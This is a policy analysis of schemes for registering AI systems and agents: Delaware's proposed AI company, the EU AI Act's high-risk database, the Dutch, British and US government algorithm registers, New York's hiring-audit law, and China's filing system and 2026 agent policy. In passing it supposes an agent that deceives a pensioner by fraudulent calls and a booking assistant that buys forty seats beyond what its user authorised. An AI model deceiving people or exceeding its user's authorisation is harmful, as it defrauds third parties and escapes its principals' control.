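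Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, may test the idea. In *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) describe an "artificial intelligence company" that an AI agent would manage from day to day. Its single owner would not be liable for its debts unless the owner failed to provide adequate capital or used the company for fraud or a wilful breach of the law. The company would have to keep an activity log and tell counterparties that it was a temporary test entity. A committee of officials, lawyers and technologists would decide which companies to admit, and officials could suspend them. The programme would end after 30 months. Consumer-protection and criminal law would apply in full. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and Nay runs the company leading the partnership, so both have an interest in the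 proposal.

These safeguards answer much of the objection for counterparties such as the airline, which can read the notice and refuse the deal or ask for payment in advance. They do less for people who never agreed to deal with the agent, whose protection depends on how much capital the owner must provide. An amount that covers a mistaken flight booking could be far too small for an agent that places thousands of fraudulent calls. Veil-piercing, Werbach's remedy for abuse, comes only after a lawsuit and would not normally help if the operator was honest but the bond was too small. Setting the right amount requires data on losses, which insurers would get from registration only after the first companies had received protection from liability.

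## The European Union's database of high-risk AI systems

Most of the company-law schemes are still proposals, but the European Union has passed a law to create a register. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and requires organisations to enter many of the "high-risk" ones in a central database. The Act has no separate category for agents, so an agent belongs in the database only if it meets the same criteria as other AI systems.

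### Which systems are high-risk

Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its provider intends it for a sensitive use listed in Annex III. These uses fall into eight areas: education, employment, policing, migration, the courts, biometrics, critical infrastructure and essential services. The database covers only Annex III systems.

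Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that its Annex III system poses no significant risk if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or prepares material for a later assessment. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. The Commission has drafted guidelines on how to apply these conditions. It invited comments until 23 June 2026 but set no date for a final version, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

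The "provider" is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, sets out both definitions. In the flight example, the travel company would be the provider if the assistant carries its name, even though a laboratory trained the model. The traveller, who uses the assistant privately, would be neither a provider nor a deployer.

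### Who registers and what an entry contains

The current text of the registration duty, in the European Commission's *Article 49*, requires providers to register themselves and each high-risk system before launch. A foreign provider may do so through an authorised representative in the EU. Providers that rely on the Article 6(3) exception must register too. Public authorities and EU bodies must register their use of a high-risk system. Private deployers need not, although a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71* allows them to register voluntarily.

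The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists the information that each party must submit and keep up to date.

| Entry | Who submits it | Main contents | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk system | Provider | Contact details, product name, intended purpose, data used and operating logic, status, countries where it is available, declaration of conformity, instructions for use | Anyone |
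| System exempted under Article 6(3) | Provider | Contact details, product name, intended purpose, the condition relied on, status | Anyone |
| Public body's use of a high-risk system | The public body | Contact details, link to the provider's entry, summaries of impact assessments | Anyone |
| Systems for policing, migration and border control | Provider or public body | A shorter version of the entries above | The Commission and certain national authorities |
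| Critical infrastructure | Provider | Article 49 requires only registration at national level | Article 49 does not specify |

The shorter entries for policing and migration leave out the system's data and logic, the declaration of conformity and the impact assessments. If the provider has exempted its system, the entry also leaves out the condition the provider relied on, so even officials with access would have to ask for that information. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

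The European Commission's *Article 71* requires the Commission to run the database and make its public part easy to navigate and machine-readable. Providers must prove their identity before they register a system, with documents that vary by member state, according to the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The contents of an entry receive less scrutiny. According to the same page, an independent assessor's certificate is needed only for biometric systems, so the entry for a hiring tool would rely on the provider's own declaration that the tool complies.

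### A check on self-exemption

Providers decide for themselves whether their systems are exempt, and they have a financial reason to claim the exemption because exempt systems avoid the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality and human oversight. The duty to register these systems gives regulators a list of claims to examine and lets a rejected job applicant find out whether the maker of the screening software claimed an exemption.

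In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this duty as part of a package to simplify the Act. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept it. Its preamble calls registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". However, the law removed two fields from the entry, a short summary of the provider's reasons for claiming the exception and the list of member states where the system is available.

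The public can therefore see that the maker of a CV tool considers it only preparatory, but not its reasons. Regulators lose less information, because the provider must still document its full assessment before launch and national authorities can request it. However, an inspector in Lisbon can no longer tell from the entry whether the product is on sale in Portugal.

The registration duty also has a gap that predates the amendment. It applies to providers that accept that their system falls within Annex III but invoke the exception, so a provider that maintains its product is outside Annex III registers nothing. The check is therefore likely to work best on companies that are already fairly candid.

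### The position in December 2026

It is doubtful that anyone has to register yet. The amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, including the classification rules in Article 6 and the main requirements for providers and deployers. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The law did not postpone Article 49, which requires registration, so that article has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

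According to a press report quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, registration appears to have moved to the second half of 2027, but companies could arguably still have had to register by August 2026. The later date seems the better reading because Article 49 depends on a classification that does not yet apply, and a provider cannot sensibly declare that its system meets requirements that have not taken effect. However, the wording leaves room for the earlier date.

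Even in December 2027, many existing products will remain outside the database. The Act will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the new rules start. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A company that launches a hiring agent in November 2027 could therefore stay off the register for years if it doesn't change the design significantly. Agents change often, and replacing the underlying model might well count as a significant change, but the law does not address that case.

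The database was still a test version in late August 2026. The European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database* calls it the official database, but the page is labeled "POC", presumably for proof of concept. The Commission's *High-risk AI systems*, which lists the site's entries, showed 23 systems, including one from a provider called "High Risk Test CY" that gave "TESTING DATA" as the information its system used. Another entry, a power-grid manager, appeared under essential services, although critical infrastructure belongs in national registers. The Commission's *Deployments* listed 22 uses by public bodies, including one by "Demo Deployer".

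These entries are evidently placeholders and do not show which high-risk systems companies actually sell. They do show the fields a visitor will eventually see, which are a number such as HRAIS-237084, the product, the provider, the information used, the area of use and the status. Registration is probably not due until late 2027, so the Commission is under little pressure to open a working version soon.

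### A shopping agent, a hiring agent and a general assistant

Once the duty applies in full, the travel company will not have to register its booking assistant. Buying flights is not an Annex III use, so the company has no Article 6(3) exception to claim or record. An airline that searches the database for the assistant will not find it, but this is not a reason for suspicion, because most legitimate agents will be missing too. When the Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements under it. The agent that deceived the pensioner by telephone would also be missing. Its provider would have to make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, but would not have to register it. If the booking assistant also assessed whether the traveller was creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, it would fall under Annex III, which includes credit scoring.

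Suppose a software firm sells an agent that searches job boards for candidates, ranks them and invites the best to interviews. Recruitment is an Annex III use, and ranking people on their personal characteristics is profiling, so the firm cannot use the exception and must register the agent before selling it. If the agent only scheduled interviews, the firm could probably call this a narrow procedural task and submit the shorter entry.

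A private employer that uses the ranking agent does not have to register its use. A city council must register its use, link it to the software firm's entry and add a summary of its assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. If the agent gives its product name to a job board, the board can look up the firm's contact details, the agent's purpose and its instructions for use, but not which private employer sent the agent. A council's entry shows that the council uses the product, but not whether it sent a particular request.

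The third case is a manager who asks a general office assistant to rank 200 applications and write to the best five candidates. The assistant does the same work as the hiring agent, but whether it must be registered depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines by what the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider must register the assistant if it markets it for recruitment, but not if it markets it only for general office work.

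The duty may then fall on the employer instead. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. An employer that sets up the assistant as a permanent hiring agent would probably meet this test. It is much less clear whether a manager who types a single request would. Many small employers will not know the rule exists.

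An employer in this position may get little help from the original provider. The original provider must normally cooperate with the new one, and the 2026 amendments specify that this includes handing over technical documentation, describing known failures and giving access for testing. The original provider is still exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Providers of general assistants have a strong incentive to include that restriction in their terms, and an employer that ignores it could have to register a system that it lacks the information to assess. The job board would see the same assistant regardless of who had registered it, or whether anyone had.

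### What a service could not look up

The Act does not require an agent to send its registration number when it contacts a service such as a job board, nor does it require the job board to check the agent's registration. If an agent did send a number, the job board could not confirm that the sender was entitled to use it, because the numbers are public and the entries contain no cryptographic keys. Drake's proposed registry has the opposite weakness, with keys but no contact details. Because the EU entries are machine-readable, a company could build a tool that searches them in a fraction of a second, but the tool could not reliably match a request to an entry.

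Each entry describes a product, so it does not record private users or the limits they have set. These omissions are reasonable in a database meant for market surveillance, and they protect users' privacy. But the database also leaves out private deployers and most kinds of AI system, so the Commission overstates its coverage in claiming that it gives a comprehensive view of the AI systems deployed across the EU.

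Classification by intended purpose is a more serious problem for agents. It suits a product such as exam-marking software, which has one main use that its provider chooses. With a general agent, the user often chooses the purpose, and may have the same agent buy a flight and screen job applicants, so no single entry written before launch could describe it well.

### The argument that the Act does not fit agents

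Otsuka and colleagues argue that the Act classifies risk without assigning responsibility when an agent goes beyond what its user authorised. If the booking assistant bought forty seats instead of one, the Act would not determine whether the traveller, the travel company or the airline should bear the loss. This criticism is a little unfair to the Act as a whole, since it is mainly a product-safety law and other laws deal with compensation, but it applies more strongly to the database. An investigator could learn from an entry what the provider intended the product to do, but would need other records to establish what the user had allowed.

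The European Commission considers the AI Act's existing definitions sufficient to cover agents. In the April 2026 version of its answers to common questions, it says that an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model and counts as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. These include the bans on harmful manipulation and, for high-risk agents, the duty to register. The Commission can also consider an agent's autonomy and use of tools when it decides whether the underlying model poses systemic risk. The Act otherwise presumes systemic risk from the computing power used in training. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary and says that it will consider further strategies "if need be". It has also invited bids for work on evaluating the safety and security of agents.

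This shows that the Act covers agents, which few critics would dispute, but it does not address a problem with the duty to register. Whether a provider must register an agent depends on the purpose the provider states, while the risk depends on what the user asks the agent to do.

The 2026 amendments to the Act did not address this. They mention "Agentic AI" only in a new list of codes that conformity assessment bodies, the organisations that test and certify systems, use to describe the technologies they can assess. This does not affect who must register. A more useful change gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for supervising systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or group that developed the model. The Office would therefore supervise a general assistant sold by the laboratory that trained its model, and could investigate whether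 the laboratory was in practice promoting it for recruitment. National authorities would usually still supervise a hiring agent that another firm built on the same model.

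## Government algorithm registers in the Netherlands, Britain and the United States

The EU database still holds test entries, so it does not yet show whether organisations will fill in a register. Public bodies in the Netherlands, Britain and the United States have listed their algorithms and AI tools for several years, and auditors have examined some of the results. These lists are the best evidence of how many organisations register, and how carefully, when a law requires it or a ministry asks them to. They were not designed for agents, and an airline would have no reason to check one before selling an agent a ticket.

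### The Dutch Algorithm Register

The Dutch government launched its Algorithm Register in early 2022 for ministries, municipalities and other public bodies. These bodies sort their algorithms into high-risk AI systems as the AI Act defines them, other "impactful" algorithms, and the rest. The register also accepts software that is not AI, such as a decision tree that helps the health inspectorate choose which new care providers to examine first. Entries give the category, any impact assessment, whether the algorithm is in use, and the considerations for and against using it.

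No law requires Dutch government bodies to register their algorithms. In a 2025 letter to the lower house (Tweede Kamer), *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, state secretary Van Marum wrote that a legal duty was not yet appropriate. He preferred to develop standards that independent auditors could test, and noted that ministries had promised to register their high-risk systems by the end of 2025.

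The register held 675 entries in January 2025. According to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026), it held 1,034 in July 2025 and 1,450 on 5 June 2026. Only 41 of the 1,450 entries concerned high-risk systems and 653 concerned impactful algorithms, so more than half fell into the least important category. Coverage varied widely between cities. Amsterdam had published 69 entries and Utrecht 45, while Maastricht and Dordrecht had joined but published nothing and Gouda had not joined.

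The number of missing entries is much harder to estimate, because nobody has a full list of the algorithms in use. In December 2024 the Open State Foundation's *Maar transparantie is wel mogelijk* (2024) put coverage at 2% of the estimated number of impactful government algorithms. The register has roughly doubled in size since then, so if that estimate was about right, coverage is probably still below 10%.

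Some bodies have counted their own algorithms, which gives firmer figures. A 2025 letter to the Tweede Kamer reports that customs had identified 48 impactful algorithms and published all of them. The tax office had identified 84 and dealt with 39, publishing 35 entries because it grouped some together. According to another letter to the Tweede Kamer, the government's enterprise agency had published only four entries before a task force found 38 algorithms there. The agency then published nine more entries. It had evidently published so few before because it knew little about its own software.

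The state secretary also asked the government's internal auditor to test the register. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) summarises the findings, which appeared in October 2026. The auditors checked 37 entries from ten national bodies. Almost all the administrative fields were in order, but most of the substantive ones departed from the publication standard. The field for considerations listed almost only advantages, the field for impact assessments was empty in two thirds of entries, and an outsider could not follow a third of the entries.

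Five of the ten bodies had no procedure for registering algorithms they had bought, and it was not always clear whether an algorithm's developer or its user should register it. The same question would arise with agents. If the travel company in the flight example buys its assistant from a software firm, each company may assume the other has registered it.

### Britain's transparency standard

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) began as a voluntary scheme in 2022. In February 2024 the government announced that it would become mandatory for central departments, and the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) set out the details that December. The requirement also covers some arm's-length bodies, which are public bodies that work at a distance from ministers. The government only encourages the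 rest of the public sector, including local councils, to take part.

A UK government department must publish a record of an algorithmic tool if the tool significantly influences decisions or interacts with the public, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). Each record explains how the tool works, why the department uses it and how it affects decisions. The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows exemptions where publication could harm law enforcement, health and safety or commercial interests, or help people game the system.

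Making the scheme mandatory increased the number of published records. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), a post on the official blog Data in government, counted 59 records in May 2025. Of these, 53 were less than a year old, so two years of voluntary publication had produced about six. By April 2026 there were 125, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic Transparency Corpus*, an unofficial compilation, later reached 136 records from 73 public bodies.

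The order alone was not enough. Elena Hess-Rheingans, who was responsible for getting departments to adopt the standard, told the Open Government Partnership that agreement in a meeting "doesn't mean teams will immediately submit their ATRS records". Her team drew up a plan for working with departments, and the government promised to publish, by the end of 2025, a record of every in-scope tool that departments had identified by March of that year. It met the target, but because departments drew up the list, a tool that a department overlooked would not count as missing. There seems to have been no British audit comparable to the Dutch one.

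### The American federal inventories

US federal agencies must report their uses of AI every year to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) traces this requirement to several laws and executive actions, including an OMB memo of April 2025. The Defense Department is exempt from some of the reporting. Each entry covers one use of AI, so an agency that uses one model for two purposes reports it twice. The entry also records the use's stage of development and whether it is "high-impact", in which case the agency must follow minimum risk-management practices.

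The 2025 US federal inventory lists 3,611 AI uses, up from 1,757 in 2024. Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counts 41 participating agencies in 2025, up from 21 in 2023. OMB gives 56 for 2025, perhaps because it includes agencies with nothing to list individually.

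This growth is a poor measure of compliance. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that it probably came from both better reporting and new uses, and also from NASA. NASA reported 425 uses, up from about 18, which accounts for over a fifth of the total increase. Agencies also varied widely in how many high-impact uses they disclosed.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) excuses agencies from describing every use of ordinary commercial software, because doing so would be impracticable. Agencies instead report these uses together and certify each year that they exist. The exception is sensible, but general office assistants are also commercial products, and many are becoming agents, so an agency's most widely used agent might have no entry of its own.

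Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed earlier inventories from 23 civilian agencies and told 15 of them to add required information and align their data with the guidance. FedScoop reported that the original November deadline for the 2025 inventories fell during a government shutdown, and OMB did not publish the combined list until April 2026.

### New York City's hiring law

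New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires disclosure from private employers rather than public bodies. Employers that use certain software to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences in results between sexes and racial groups. They must post the audit results on their websites and tell applicants about the software. There is no central register, so finding the results means searching each employer's site.

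For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers trained 155 Cornell University students to search as job seekers would. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell graduates. The researchers checked the findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed. They found that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

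These 95% of employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers an employer only if its software "substantially assists" a hiring decision. That means the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether it meets this test. A firm can therefore be covered while another using identical software is not, because the second says its recruiters give more weight to interviews. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

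An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website therefore cannot tell whether the employer has no such software, has decided it is exempt or is ignoring the law. The researchers call this "null compliance". It made enforcement difficult, because a complaint needs some sign of a violation, and it meant nobody could calculate how many covered employers complied.

Employers also had a reason not to publish their audits. American regulators tend to look more closely at a hiring process if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. The city's law does not forbid such results, but an employer that publishes them gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination. Of the 386 ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 80%. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The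 city's fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but a discrimination suit could cost more. The city could also investigate only after a complaint, and the researchers knew of none.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 public audits from the first 16 months of New York City's AI hiring law, Local Law 144, and described how hard they were to locate. In December 2025 the state's comptroller, its chief auditor, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, most of which the city had missed. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations. Their firm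 sells bias audits and so gains from stricter enforcement.

### What predicts compliance

| Scheme | What triggers the duty | Who enforces it | Penalty | Benefit of being listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch register | No legal duty; each body classifies its own algorithms | Nobody; the ministry encourages publication | None | Little beyond reputation |
| British standard | A tool significantly influences decisions or deals with the public | A central digital team follows up with departments | No fine | Little beyond reputation |
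| American inventories | Any use of AI, with commercial software grouped together | OMB, with occasional audits by GAO | No fine | Little beyond reputation |
| Local Law 144 | Software "substantially assists" a hiring decision, as the employer sees it | The city, after a complaint | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day | Negative: it supplies evidence for lawsuits |

Four schemes are too few to separate these factors, and they differ in other ways too, but a named enforcer that actively pursues compliance seems to matter more than the size of the fine. Britain got results from departments without fines, while New York had substantial fines but nobody looking for violations. A vague rule about what is covered does the most harm when the organisation applying it would rather not be covered. Dutch bodies also classify their own algorithms, but they have less to lose by publishing.

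None of the four registers offers much in return for being listed, which may help explain why so many entries are poor. Officials who have to fill in a form that no one uses will do the minimum. Making disclosure mandatory does not fix this. Australia made AI transparency statements mandatory for federal agencies in February 2025, and a year later ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that many were hard to find or uninformative.

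### How far this carries over to agents

Companies that run agents will probably register less readily than government departments do. A minister can order a department to publish, and the department has no competitors who might read the entry. A Dutch cybersecurity law provides more direct evidence. Since 15 August 2026 it has required providers of essential services, many of them private companies, to register with the national cybersecurity centre. More than half had not done so when the duty began, according to enquiries by the magazine that published *Helft NIS2-organisaties mist deadline* (Monterie, 2026). The reasons were unclear, and the figure may have improved quickly. It does suggest that companies may not all register by the start date, even when the law requires it and they have had years to prepare.

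All of this evidence concerns organisations with an address and a reputation, not fraudsters, who have good reason to stay off any register.

A job applicant usually cannot see whether software ranked her, but an airline can often see that an agent is on its site and could look it up in a register. If airlines refused or slowed down unregistered agents, operators would benefit from registering, which they do not under the government schemes. The airlines' logs would also give a regulator a rough count of unregistered agents, a kind of figure the New York researchers had no way to obtain. The count would miss agents that work through a customer's own browser and those that telephone people at home. A pensioner who receives such a call, like the job applicant, may not know that software is involved and has nothing to look up.

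## China's filing system and its 2026 policy on agents

The Dutch, British and American registers mostly list software that public bodies use. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs a filing system in which companies submit the entries and risk losing their service if they don't. The system predates the current interest in agents but already covers some of them, and a May 2026 policy document could extend it to many more.

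### Two filings and a lighter registration

Algorithm filing comes from rules that took effect in March 2022. They cover software that recommends, ranks, filters or generates content, or makes scheduling decisions. According to *A Full Analysis of China's AI Regulations*, a law firm's guide (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), providers must file an algorithm and assess its security if it has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", meaning that the service can influence what people think or get them to act together. Rules on deep synthesis, which is software that produces text, voices, images or virtual people, applied the same test from January 2023. They require both the firms that supply the technology and those that offer the service to file.

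Generative AI services have a separate filing. *China Trends and Developments* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a product that combines a generative model with search and ranking algorithms. Its maker files the model through the provincial office of the CAC and the two algorithms with the central office. Together, the filings require developers to disclose how they manage risk, protect data, keep records, moderate content and provide for human oversight. Developers must also submit technical documents and assessments of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

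A company that builds its app on another company's model has an easier route. If the model is already on file, the company only has to register the app with the local cyberspace office. In a Chinese version of the flight example, the travel company could build its booking assistant on a filed model and register the assistant locally. It might not have to register, though, because a program that buys plane tickets seems unlikely to be able to mobilise the public.

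### What the public sees

The CAC regularly announces which generative AI services have completed filing. An app must show the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number, in a prominent place or on its product page. Since 9 November 2026 one website has handled filings for generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain, and the public can search it, according to the CAC's *Notice on the Launch of the Filing System* (2026). A user can therefore confirm that a service went through the procedure, but cannot tell from the number how well the service did in its assessments.

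The CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026) lists totals of 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps by 31 October 2026. At the end of 2025 there were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Registered apps more than doubled in ten months, while filed services grew by two thirds. Neither total includes algorithm filings.

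Some of these services are agents. The CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026) gives phone assistants as a typical example. Beijing already has phone assistants from Xiaomi, Samsung and Doubao on file, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Ten Measures to Make Agents More Capable* (2026). But they are on file as generative AI services, so the procedure deals mainly with the content they produce and much less with what they can buy, send or delete.

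Companies have a strong reason to file. Yin and colleagues warn that the CAC may take down an unfiled public service, particularly one that has many users or generates illegal content. The CAC acted against more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of a 2026 campaign against AI misuse, according to *AI Monthly* (2026), a digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. That figure does not separate missing filings from other violations, but it suggests far more active enforcement than New York's hiring law has had.

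### What the Implementation Opinions propose

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the industry ministry and the economic planning agency (the National Development and Reform Commission) published the Implementation Opinions on the Standardised Application and Innovative Development of Agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates the full text. The policy defines agents as systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution, without setting a minimum degree of autonomy. Most of its 38 items promote the industry, including 19 areas of use from farming to court work. An earlier policy had set a target of more than 70% adoption of agents and smart devices by 2027.

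Item 4 proposes to "explore" registration platforms for agents. These would manage agents' digital identities, let others search for agents, and hold declarations of what each agent can do. People could also look up an agent's developer, deployment, interface protocols and compliance certificates. This is close to the agent card that Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024. It would also include developer information, which Drake's proposed registry omits, so an airline that looked up the assistant could at least find a company to contact.

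If a software firm wrote the assistant and a travel company runs it, the airline cannot identify the operator from the developer's name, unless the agencies decide that "deployment methods" includes the operator's identity. Item 4 also does not cover the user's permission. Item 6 deals with that separately, by distinguishing decisions that only the user may take, decisions that need the user's authorisation and decisions the agent may take alone. It reserves the final say for the user. The Opinions do not link these limits to the registration platforms, so the airline could learn that the assistant can buy tickets, but not that the traveller had set a limit of €200.

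Item 11 sorts agents by where people use them and how much harm they could do. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the relevant regulators would decide which uses to allow and apply filing, testing and product recalls. A recall would presumably mean withdrawing a faulty version or forcing an update. For lower-risk uses, such as everyday entertainment and office work, companies would assess their own compliance and report information, while platforms and industry bodies would set further rules.

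Item 11 does not list the sensitive sectors. The best clue to what they are is item 3, which supports mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. Geopolitechs also expects stricter treatment for agents in finance, the courts and government approvals. The booking assistant is hard to classify because it is neither entertainment nor office work, and it deals with both transport and payments. Many ordinary consumer agents would also be hard to classify.

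### Do the Opinions bind companies?

Sources describe the document's status differently. In *China's new AI rules*, a commentary for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Zhao includes the agent policy among three "regulatory developments" that China introduced in July 2026, and sees them as a shift towards detailed, operational rules. The state news agency Xinhua calls the document guidelines in *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026).

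The Chinese text supports Xinhua's account and suggests that the document is policy, not binding regulation. Its title calls it *shishi yijian* (实施意见), "implementation opinions", a form Chinese authorities use for policy. The preamble, which Sinocism prints in Chinese beside a translation, gives its purpose as carrying out (落实) the State Council's "AI+" opinions, which are also a policy document. Binding Chinese regulations normally begin by naming the laws that authorise them, but this document names none. It has no effective date or penalties, and its last section assigns tasks to government agencies.

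The Opinions do not bind private companies by themselves. The strongest wording to the contrary is a principle that makes safety, reliability and trustworthiness a "bottom-line requirement" (底线要求) for developing agents, but it appears among the guiding principles and gives no company a specific duty. Item 11 provides for filing "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards", so any obligation to file an agent has to come from another rule.

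They may still influence how organisations use agents. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer quoted in *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a summary of coverage by the magazine Caixin, considers them a guide for governments, public institutions, state-owned firms and major platforms on how to run pilots and roll out agents. A state-owned airline, for example, would probably follow them even though the law doesn't require it to.

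The Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI services, which five agencies announced on 10 April, took effect in July, according to GMT8 Press' *Personified interactive service providers are not allowed to provide user interaction data* (2026). Nothing in the Opinions about filing agents took effect that month. The Measures cover services that imitate human companionship or personality. A companion service that reaches a threshold such as one million registered users must undergo a security assessment, but a booking assistant would normally fall outside the rule.

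Another July text, a draft revision of the 2000 Internet Information Services Measures, could matter more for agents in the long run. The CAC published it on 3 July for comment until 2 August. CCTV News's *New Draft Measures Cover Online AI and the Protection of Minors* (2026) reports that under the draft, nobody could provide internet information services in China without approval from the telecoms authorities. Wang Limei, a law professor quoted in the article, points out that such services now include agents. If the State Council adopted the draft as written, the approval requirement would be binding and possibly much broader than the present filing test.

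### Standards and trial registries since May

Item 3 of the Opinions calls for wider use of national and industry standards for connecting agents, including the Agent Interconnection Protocol (AIP). By early July, China had published its first national standards on the subject, the seven-part GB/Z 185-2026 series. They cover overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, capability descriptions, discovery, interaction and tool use. Zhu (2026), in *The Agent Internet Moves from Concept to Practice*, reports that the industry ministry considers foreign protocols such as MCP and A2A, which connect agents to tools and to one another, insufficient for China's needs and sees no settled consensus on them yet.

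Under these standards, an agent has an identity code, an account and a credential, and another system can authenticate it before they work together. The standards are guidance, so companies don't have to follow them. More than 2,000 agents in key industries had nevertheless received codes by late July, according to Yicai's *Issuing ID Cards to AI* (2026).

Several organisations have since opened services that resemble parts of item 4. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, began a trial of its agent identity network in the autumn. The network registers identifiers, verifies identities and helps agents find one another, through centres in Beijing, Xiamen and elsewhere. Securities Times's *CAICT's Agent Identifier and Identity Network Opens to the Public* reports that companies, universities and individual developers can apply to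 join.

CNNIC, which manages China's domain names, has launched a different platform with Alibaba Cloud. According to IT168's *Alibaba Cloud and CNNIC Launch a Trusted Platform for Agents* (2026), the platform ties each agent's identity to the domain name system, uses certificates to prove that the identity is legitimate, and keeps a log that nobody can alter undetected. Two agents check each other's identity before opening an encrypted connection. An airline could use this to refuse an impostor agent, although a certificate would not show whether the traveller had authorised the purchase.

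A third platform appeared on 4 November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. It assigns identity codes and lets one system look up agents registered in another, according to Science and Technology Daily's *The Intelligent Internet Makes Agents Connectable and Trustworthy* (2026). Twenty organisations, including CAICT, Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched a voluntary convention at the conference on trust and connections between agents, according to the same newspaper's *Secure Agent Interconnection Gets a Self-Discipline Convention* (2026).

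These projects do not yet form a national agent registry. None of the reports describes a requirement to join, and it is unclear how the three platforms relate to one another or to the 2,000 codes issued in July. The government may be testing alternatives before choosing one. Until it does, an agent could hold several identities, and a service would have to know which platform to check.

### A rule for phones with agents inside

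The industry ministry has gone further with devices. On 6 November it issued a notice on phones, tablets, wearables and other telecoms equipment sold with an agent installed. *Industry Ministry Strengthens Network-Access Management for Agent Devices* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the notice provides for risk assessments and more detailed tests before such devices may connect to the network. Before updating an installed agent remotely, a company must prepare a plan, have experts evaluate it and seek comments. People's Daily Online's *AI Watch* (2026) summed up the change by saying that agents on phones would now need a licence to work.

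This partly addresses a weakness of most registries, which is that an agent can change after approval. The ministry also has leverage over manufacturers, because they need network access to sell phones. But the notice works through the device, so it does not cover an assistant that runs entirely in a data centre and contacts the airline from there.

The notice also encourages app developers to declare whether agents may operate their apps. An airline could use such a declaration to keep phone agents out of its app. That may suit a company worried about fraud, but it would exclude legitimate assistants along with fraudulent ones. Checking each agent would let the airline tell them apart.

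### The case for building on filing

China has an advantage over governments that would have to build a filing system from nothing. Thousands of companies and officials already know the procedure, there is now one website for it, and a regulator with the power to remove services enforces it. Companies are using the system, with filed services growing from 748 to 1,245 in ten months. The government could add an agent's tools, permissions and operator to the existing form without setting up a new authority.

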